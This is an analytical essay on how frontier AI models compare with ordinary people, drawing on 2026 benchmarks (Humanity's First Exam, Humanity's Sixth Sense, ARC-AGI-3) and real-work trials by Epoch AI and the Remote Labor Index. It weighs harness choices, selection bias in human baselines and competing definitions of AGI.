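They give only invented examples of these, because nobody has the data for a real one. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, and many of those that exist are public. The missing tests matter a lot for language models. Mollick complained that Claude Fable couldn't tell when its own work was too long or too dull, which is a problem of metacognition that no standard exam would have revealed.

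Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system as a customer gets it, including any built-in tools, so notes saved between sessions could count towards memory. But Khoja and Hiscott think that real long-term memory needs a dedicated solution, perhaps one that makes lasting changes to the model's parameters. For a comparison with people, testing the whole system is the better choice if people can use a notebook too. Otherwise, the system could consult its notes while people had to rely on memory alone.

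Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would make a system smarter than most people. Suppose a system outperforms 97% of people on reasoning, 95% on problem solving, 90% on generation, 70% on social cognition, 65% on executive functions and 60% on attention. It does worse on memory (45%), metacognition (40%), perception (35%) and learning (30%). Three simple rules give different answers:

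| Rule | The invented system | People who would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median on average | Passes, with an average of 63% | 50% |
| Above the median on most faculties | Passes, with 6 out of 10 | 45% |
| Above the median on every faculty | Fails on 4 out of 10 | 9% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that any two faculties correlate at 0.5. A person is then equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten. Of these 11 possibilities, five (six to ten faculties) satisfy the second rule and only one satisfies the third.

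Each rule has a drawback. The average can hide a serious weakness, as Fourati complains. The count can change because of tiny differences near the median. If the invented system outperformed only 48% of people on attention and executive functions, its average would still be 60%, but it would fail because it would be above the median on only four faculties. About 91% of people would fail the strictest rule. The invented system fails it too, although on the same assumptions its overall average is higher than that of about 74% of people.

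Someone who predicts that a model will be smarter than most people therefore has to choose a rule in advance.

### Why a list of failures proves little

Critics of language models look for questions that the models get wrong, and some benchmark builders do too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, excluded any that leading models could already answer. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it gives almost no information about how common failures are.

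Suppose a critic wants 20 embarrassing mistakes for an article. If a model fails one ordinary question in ten, the critic needs about 200 questions. If it fails one in 1,000, the critic needs about 20,000, but users of a popular chatbot ask far more than that every day and post the funniest answers online. The two articles would look much the same, although one model fails 100 times as often as the other.

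The effect on a benchmark can be even larger. Suppose a model answers 98% of 10,000 ordinary questions correctly and a typical person answers 95%. Their mistakes are unrelated, so they miss only ten questions in common. One researcher builds a test from the 200 questions the model missed, and another builds one from the 500 the person missed. The model scores 0% on the first test and 98% on the second, while the person scores 95% on the first and 0% on the second.

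| Questions | Model's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 98% | 95% |
| The 200 that the model missed | 0% | 95% |
| The 500 that the person missed | 98% | 0% |

Anyone who saw only the 200-question test would conclude that the model was very bad at things people find easy, although it outscored the person on the whole pool of questions. The 500-question test would make the person look just as bad. People rarely take a test like the second one, because nobody specializes in collecting ordinary adults' mistakes.

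A hostile reviewer could easily make people look unintelligent by citing only their mistakes. In the Turing test experiment, interrogators talked to both ELIZA and a real person, and they judged ELIZA to be the human in 23% of those games. One of them explained that an AI wouldn't be so rude. The reviewer could write that adults can't tell a person from a 60-year-old program that follows simple rules. This would be true of some verdicts but misleading about people in general, since most of the verdicts on ELIZA were correct.

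Searching for failures can still be useful. A single failure that anyone can reproduce refutes the claim that a model beats people at everything. Repeating the questions also separates slips from lasting weaknesses. If the model's mistakes in the imagined pool were random slips, it would get about 98% of the 200 questions right on a second try. If it missed them all again, and most were about reading diagrams, the researcher would have found a real weakness. But finding out how much that weakness matters would still require the full pool or a sample of everyday tasks.

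Selective reporting can also make models look more capable than they are. A company chooses which scores to include when it announces a new model, and a supporter can list the exams that models pass while leaving out the things they do badly.

### Definitions that disagree about the same system

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines this opposite kind of selection, in which the person making a claim picks favourable tasks. The paper rates definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five points:

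1. Could someone turn the definition into a test whose result competent people would accept?
2. Does it require breadth, with the areas fixed in advance?
3. Does it state whether the system has to set its own goals?
4. Does it specify the people or standard that the system has to match?
5. Does a result keep the same meaning over time?

None of the definitions rates high on all five points. Among those that set a standard, the popular idea that AGI means doing better than people on cognitive tasks rates worst. It gets a partial mark on the first point and low marks on the other four, because supporters can choose both the tasks and the people after seeing what a model can do. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has met the definition and who can change it.

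Aguilera Briones applies definitions of AGI to the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold if AGI only means good performance on a suitable list of tasks. It fails under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which also uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark but requires all ten abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and whether the claim meets that definition is unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers on a large scale. The claim combines the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding definition with the list of tasks from an easy one.

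These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, and one already looks out of date. The paper rejected the claim under a definition of intelligence as learning new skills efficiently, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes as a test of exploring, modeling the surroundings, setting goals and planning.

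ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh said ARC Prize's puzzles measure only a very specific part of AGI, according to the Australian Computer Society. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that no single test will ever be enough. A high score on such a test is therefore only one piece of evidence for general intelligence, though a low score can count against it.

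Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and says that independent raters still need to try the method. At least one rating looks generous. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets top marks for specifying whom the system has to match because it names the well-educated adult, but Burnell and colleagues criticise the lack of test results from people.

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared it with a long list of proposed tests for AGI and found that none was generally accepted. The tests differ so much that a system could pass several and have no chance at others. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's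 home and make a pot of coffee. Most adults would pass the coffee test, but they would fail the Lovelace Test if it required real originality.

Several tests had no result for Astra. The AGI Society's entries for the Turing and Lovelace tests rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, so a reader who accepted either entry as conclusive would still have to assume that Astra does at least as well.

The table below compares the main proposals on the four questions. The last row is Marcus and Brundage's bet about the state of AI at the end of 2027.

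| Proposal | Which people | Which abilities | How combined | What would count against a claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | Students and paid volunteers | Seeming human in a short chat | Share of games won | A share clearly below 50%, though new instructions may raise it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten, from human intelligence research | Ordinary average | Any total below 100% |
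| Fourati | A well-educated adult | The same ten | A mean that punishes low scores | One ability near zero |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults who finished secondary school | Ten faculties | No single rule | Being below the median on a faculty, if the claim covers all ten |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ordinary adults, experts and exceptional people | Ten tasks | At least eight | Seven or fewer by the deadline |

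Burnell and colleagues come closest to comparing models with the typical person, but they have no results yet. Marcus and Brundage set the clearest deadline, though some of their tasks are far beyond the ability of nearly everyone.

### A prediction that could be scored

Some forecasts already have most of the necessary parts. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article by Khoja and Hiscott, he said that newer models had made him more confident. This forecast names a measure, a threshold and two dates. A system with no long-term memory could score at most 90%, so it would not qualify. But the forecast is about matching a well-educated adult, so it would need changes before it could settle whether a model is clearly smarter than most people.

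A suitable version could require a system to be above the median on at least nine of DeepMind's ten faculties, with no severe weakness on the tenth. If faculties correlate at 0.5, only about 18% of people would be above the median on nine or more, so a system that managed it would have a strong claim to be clearly smarter than most. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but both sides could agree on them beforehand. The full prediction might be that at least one AI system on sale by 31 December 2027 will meet this standard, under these conditions:

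1. An independent organisation chooses 1,000 adults at random from one country's population, including people who left school early, and pays them more for better results.
2. It tests one unchanged version of each leading company's best system, with the tools and saved notes that ordinary customers get. The people have the same instructions and time limits, and can use the web and a notebook if the systems can.
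3. Supporters and sceptics each write half of a large pool of tasks covering the ten faculties, leaving out physical movement. The organisation draws tasks from the pool at random and keeps them secret until the testing is over.
4. Each person and system attempts three equivalent versions of every task and gets credit only if all three are right, so that the result reflects reliability.
5. The prediction is correct if one system outperforms at least 55% of the people on nine or more faculties, which leaves some room for sampling error, and at least 25% on the remaining one.
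6. The prediction is wrong if the organisation completes the tests and no system meets that standard, however well any of them does on average.

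## How frontier models compare with ordinary people on tests

Nobody has run a test that meets all of those conditions, but several tests from 2026 gave people and models the same tasks. The best models did better than ordinary people on short, easy questions and unfamiliar puzzles, but much worse at working out what a picture or video implies.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 136 original questions and three variants of each, which change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture but need the same kind of thinking.

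Each model answered every question six times, without tools such as web search. Its single-try accuracy is the share of those answers that were right. The all-correct measure is the chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

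C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying this chance across the four questions gives the family's score. Six right answers give 15/15 and five give 5/15, so a single mistake in 24 answers cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

The top five models had single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, but they averaged only 85.8% on the all-correct measure. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, 16 in a row about 61% of the time and 100 in a row about 5% of the time. The top five models averaged far more than 61%, so their mistakes can't be independent.

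Instead, models tend to miss the same questions every time. Imagine a model that always fails 3% of the questions and always passes the rest. Repeating a question doesn't change its result, so it fails only the families that contain a question it misses. If those questions are spread randomly across families of four, it passes 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or about 89%, of the families. The last two columns below apply these two assumptions to each model's own accuracy.

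| Model | Single try | All 16 right, as reported | If mistakes were independent | If it always missed the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 76% |

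All six models are much closer to the last column. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries, hardly more than its chance on one try, so it nearly always misses about 11 questions. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of the underlying ability, because the models solve almost every family at least once in 16 tries. That standard is very lenient, since one right answer to one variant is enough. Astra seems to have real blind spots, but they are narrow, since a top model that misses a question in a family usually gets the other three right every time.

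Most of the blind spots involve pictures. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its all-correct score by 42 points in mathematics and symbol handling, but by only three in vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the famous version of a puzzle and ignored the detail the researchers had changed.

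Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions once, with pen and paper but no calculator, and got 80.3% right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with those that had ambiguous wording or other faults. People got 90.8% right on the 136 original questions that remained, but this selection must have raised their score.

Even so, 12 of the 18 models beat it on a single try, and GPT-6.2 Astra made about a quarter as many mistakes as the people did. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and another three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. People were least accurate on mathematics and symbols (76% of the candidate questions) and most accurate on vision (84%), the reverse of the models.

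No one measured how consistent people are. If their mistakes were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would have a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right. If each person always missed the same questions, the chance would be 68%. Both figures are below Astra's 92.4%, so the gap between single-try and all-correct scores does not by itself show that models are less reliable than people. A person answering four versions of the same question might also learn from the first or get bored by the fourth.

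The exam's main weakness is its choice of questions. The team accepted a question only if at least one model from a panel tested between May and July got it wrong, so the exam can't show how often models fail at everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The paper also doesn't report the human participants' ages, their education or how the team recruited them, so they may not be typical adults.

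### What a picture implies

People do far better than models at working out things that a picture doesn't directly show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and short videos. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and only four other models reached 40%.

One question in Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), a test that the AI company Elorian built with Scale AI, shows a long row of law journals on library shelves and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space.

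Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and only 15% passed three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions that depended on eyesight alone, needed expertise or had a disputable answer. None of these rules required a model to have failed the question, so it is harder to accuse this test than Humanity's First Exam of collecting questions that models get wrong.

However, the rule about disputable answers makes a high human score likely, because if an author and three reviewers all agree on an answer, the next person will probably agree too. The 93.1% is therefore people's score on questions selected for agreement, and they might do much worse on an unfiltered set of scenes.

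The human sample is also limited. The participants were sure of 459 answers and unsure of 63, or 522 in total, so there was apparently one human answer per question. They were annotators, not a random sample of adults. But they scored nearly 40 points higher than Astra, so ordinary adults would still be well ahead of it even if they scored 20 points lower than the annotators.

Strict marking may account for a little of the gap. Claude Opus 5 marked the models' answers, and an answer counted only if it met every point on a list written by people. In a question about a painting, the correct answer was that a traveller had entered from the bottom edge of the frame, and three models lost the mark by answering "the lower-left side". A more lenient marker might have accepted that answer, but strict marking does not explain the mistakes about the bookshelf.

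Models did worst on social questions, such as why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Astra scored 46.1% on these, and people scored 89.1%. The models can reason well enough about a scene when they have the right facts, but they often get the facts wrong. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the models' failures to misreading something visible, 41% to failing to infer something hidden, and only 5% to errors of logic.

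This gap may be closing quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%. The paper came out in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. On the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam, the all-correct score rose from 74% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 31% for Fable 5.1 to 62% for Fable 5.2. The newer models would probably do better on scenes too, though a jump to 93% would be surprising.

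### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player learns something unfamiliar. Its 135 small games come without stated rules or goals, so the player has to try moves, watch what changes and guess what counts as winning. Its human baseline includes many more people than those of the other two tests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public, of various ages, jobs and levels of education, who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. Each received about $130, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and nobody told them the study was related to AI.

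ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. This standard does not require a typical person to finish them all. Across the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished.

The scoring adds another complication. An AI system's score on a level is

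(human actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

up to a limit of 1.15, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. The later levels of a game count for more, and a level that the system doesn't finish counts as zero. The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, so those who got stuck don't affect it.

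In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the organisers had picked a method to get the result they wanted. That seems harsh, since they publish the method and the data. But momom2 is right that 100% is not an average person's score. Scoring 100% requires finishing every game and playing each level about as efficiently as the people who completed it, and most participants did not come close.

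ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This result is stronger than it sounds, because the median excludes people who failed. But it does not measure time or effort, since only moves in the game count as actions and a model can reason for any length of time between them.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen extremely fast. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

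### One model, two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other, a "provider adapter", uses features of OpenAI's interface to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and to compress long histories.

The argument had started in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score tripled when OpenAI ran the test itself with reasoning retained and old context summarised. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its set-up. ARC Prize replied that using one simple harness for every model makes comparisons fair and weaknesses easier to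 see.

News coverage then mixed up the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also noticed that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning set to "none", so it did better with its history and no extra reasoning than with only its notes and maximum reasoning.

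By December, three companies had models that scored above 97%. The scores with the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the best scores come from that article and ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by two in the other column. Which model learns new games best therefore depends on whether the models are allowed to remember what they have done.

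The adapter makes for a fairer comparison with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers the previous moves and the reasons for them. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and Astra's compact notes impressed Marcus, but the people in San Francisco didn't have to rely on it. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. But it also says that any developer can use the adapter's features, so customers can have that system.

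Some harnesses give a model much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan moves. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.7, the previous version, had scored 0.18% on ARC Prize's unpublished games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The public games may be easier, but most of that difference must come from the harness. Its designers told the models how to investigate an unknown game, and working that out is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure. A score like this is therefore much weaker evidence of how the model would compare with a person who had to find a method alone.

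The organisers warn against reading too much into a perfect score. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote after Astra's launch that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

ARC Prize's older test of static picture puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, is nearly saturated too. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%, whereas ARC Prize has put the average person's score at 60%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that it is unclear which set of puzzles the 60% refers to. GPT-6.2 would still be ahead even if that figure were a fair amount too low.

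### Self-knowledge, social awareness and children's tasks

Puzzles and games leave out a lot of what people mean by being smart, such as recognizing when a problem is beyond one's abilities or understanding what other people believe. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and 36 people on such abilities. The 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers answered 153 questions covering 13 mental functions. One question asks where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is.

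The best model scores beat the averages of all three groups on nine of the 13 functions. The median model did so on only one. Overall, the top model scored 66.8, the engineers 66.7, the PhD students 65.8, the high-school students 62.7 and the median model 57.9.

The nine wins are less impressive than they look. For each function, Li and colleagues compared the average score of 12 people with the highest of 18 model scores, which could come from a different model each time. With only 12 people and about a dozen questions per function, small differences also mean little. The median model's single win was at judging what a piece of text is for, such as testing a language model or talking to its users, which people rarely need to do in everyday life. One of the other functions is measured by a questionnaire on which people and models rate their own self-awareness, so a high score may only reflect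 a generous self-rating.

The models did worst at monitoring their own thinking, where the weakest human group beat the median model by 18%, and at knowing their limits, where the gap was 51%. The paper also reports that the median model beat the best human group by 27% on social awareness, which is hard to reconcile with that model's failure to win on any of the four social functions.

The newest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all released in 2025, so the study can't show how well Astra or Fable 5.2 can identify its own limits. It is also a poor guide to the typical adult, because two of the three human groups were highly educated and the third was still at school.

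Two other studies are also limited by old or weaker models. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The strongest models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the rest were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all the mathematics items right, but every model did about as well as guessing at mental rotation, which means telling a turned version of a shape from its mirror image. The researchers also shrank the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have removed some detail.

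CogBattery, another set of cognitive tests, covers 54 open-weight models. Its results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with people, because those models are closed.

### Where the best models stand, ability by ability

The table covers the best models that researchers had tested on each ability by early December 2026. "Ahead" and "behind" compare the models with ordinary people, as far as the human samples allow.

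| Ability | Best models | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and following rules in text | Ahead | The models' strongest area in Humanity's First Exam and one of people's weakest |
| Abstract picture puzzles | Ahead | 95.8% against about 60% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Learning a small game in one session | Ahead, if the model keeps its history | Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished, on 96% of levels |
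| Counting and locating things in pictures | Unclear | No scores for people and models on the same set of visual questions |
| Working out what a scene implies | Far behind | 53.6% against 93.1% |
| Understanding people in pictures and videos | Far behind | 46.1% against 89.1% |
| Understanding people from written stories | Unclear | Small human groups, older models and conflicting figures |
| Rotating shapes in the mind | Unclear | Older models were no better than chance, and the only people tested were children |
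| Knowing one's own limits | Probably behind | Older models only |
| Getting easy questions right every time | No human baseline | People answered each question once |
| Remembering and learning over weeks | No adequate baseline | None of these tests lasts longer than one session |
| Staying focused on a long task | No adequate baseline | The tests consist of short questions and small games |

On this evidence, GPT-6 Astra was not smarter than the typical person in all areas, because it did far worse than people at understanding ordinary scenes. It would be easy to check whether this is still true of the newest models by testing GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 on the 522 questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense, ideally along with a few hundred randomly chosen adults. The bottom two rows will take longer to fill in, because a fair test of memory over several weeks has to last that long for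 people too.

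## Whether test results carry over to paid work

People on both sides of the dispute consider paid work better evidence than short questions and small games. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of such work, and Marcus expected Astra to have trouble with the open-ended parts of that work.

A job can last for weeks, and the instructions usually leave a lot out. Someone who has to update a brochure must find the latest version, work out which prices are old, ask about any missing ones and decide when to stop. The person who needs the brochure won't be satisfied that 95% of it is right if the phone number is wrong. A test question leaves out most of this work because it already defines the problem and supplies the facts.

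Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give other reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty of tasks to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* makes the related criticism that research benchmarks often test isolated skills, which gives little idea of how fast automation is advancing.

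Realistic tasks have their own drawbacks. Graders have to rely on judgement, and marking takes so long that a trial can include only a few tasks.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

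The trial grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he argued that benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks. He suggested judging how well AI does tasks that people regularly do at work, and repeating the test as models improve. AI failed every task he chose from his own job, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

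Epoch then widened the experiment to other people's jobs. The October round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research project design and research on AI data centres. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, plus a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

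Graders marked the work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because they may have met mainly the easier requirements. If a person had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected or revised it.

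The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They were worse at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, Astra tested other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

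Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the remaining set harder, but the effect here is small. If all tasks counted equally and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on the dropped task, its average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

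The rule allowing only one attempt, without help, matters more. New employees often have their first drafts sent back too, so the most useful comparison would be with a new employee's first draft, marked against the same rubric.

### The Remote Labor Index

Epoch's tasks come from a single small organisation. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed a much broader test, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

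For every project, the researchers have a finished version by a paid professional. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they decide it is.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

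| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some of the improvement came from better harnesses (the software supporting a model), since the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger ones than earlier models had. Very little of it came from chance, which could move a score of 41.3% on 240 projects by about six points either way.

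A score of 41.3% is also closer to professional quality than it sounds, because good professionals wouldn't score 100% themselves. Suppose a second freelancer, exactly as good as the first, did each project. If the evaluators call a tie on a share *t* of the projects and split the rest evenly, the second group's score will be

*t* + (1 − *t*)/2

This comes to 50% with no ties and 75% with ties on half the projects. Fable's score should therefore be compared with a figure between 50% and 100%, depending on how readily the evaluators treat two versions as equally good.

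Fable 5.2 still fell short on 141 projects. A reader called Foundation's Edge, commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues, broke down the index's 2025 failures. In 45.6% of them the work was below a professional standard, as an amateurish logo would be, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed, as a video that stops halfway would be. Missing or broken parts are easier to check for automatically, so better models and harnesses have probably reduced them more than they have reduced poor-quality work. The faults that Epoch found in October also suggest that poor judgement now matters more than unfinished work, although Epoch was marking different tasks.

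### What Mollick had to correct

Mollick's account of his projects with Fable 5.2 includes what he had to correct. He told it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about planned park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices.

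Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. Fable's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped at a demonstration version because he worried that the business would give customers poor value for their money. Fable had assumed it could easily set up infrastructure that did not yet exist, and Mollick didn't know how it would handle sales.

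He thought a few hours of human work a week could fill the gap. Three hours a week would be about 39 times what he had offered. He admitted, though, that he would also doubt a person who promised to make him money on those terms.

Fable's reconstruction of Auden's literature course covers 35 major works from a reading list of about 6,000 pages and annotates poems with what Auden wrote about them elsewhere. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months. He rejected the first two versions and had to correct some of the literary analysis. Fable had confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered without considering what Auden had said about it. Mollick wasn't sure how much such problems were due to the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

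For the research trial, he asked Fable to find an unsolved empirical problem in his field. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the resulting research "actually interesting and useful", although Fable kept adding to this paper.

Fable needed no correction when he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions, so it read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six playable games on its first try. Anyone can see whether a key lights up, but judging whether a course is enjoyable takes taste. Epoch found a similar difference between well-defined and open-ended work.

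### Professional standards and the typical person

Very few adults could meet any of these standards. The typical person can't design an experiment on language models, build an interactive data tool or annotate Auden's reading list. If a professional's work deserves 80 out of 100, a model's 65 and a typical adult's 20, the model falls short of the professional standard but still does far better than most people would. Failing Epoch's tasks therefore doesn't show that a model is less capable than the typical person, even at those tasks.

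The freelance index sets an even higher standard. Its projects cover 23 fields, according to Foundation's Edge, and the work to match usually comes from a professional in that field. An architect who took on all 240 projects would probably do well on the building plans and badly on the music. It is hard to imagine any one person matching the professionals on 99 projects, as Fable did. If a typical adult could match them on one project in 20, which seems generous, that would be 12 projects, about an eighth of Fable's total.

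A model that passes therefore does more than the prediction requires, but only in the kinds of work tested. A model that edits video as well as a professional might still misjudge whether two more books fit on a shelf. Progress on professional work can also make little difference to ordinary use. Fable 5.2's automation rate is about twice that of Opus 5.5, but Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better for "a thousand household uses". He recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks, and models were already much better than the typical person at many of those.

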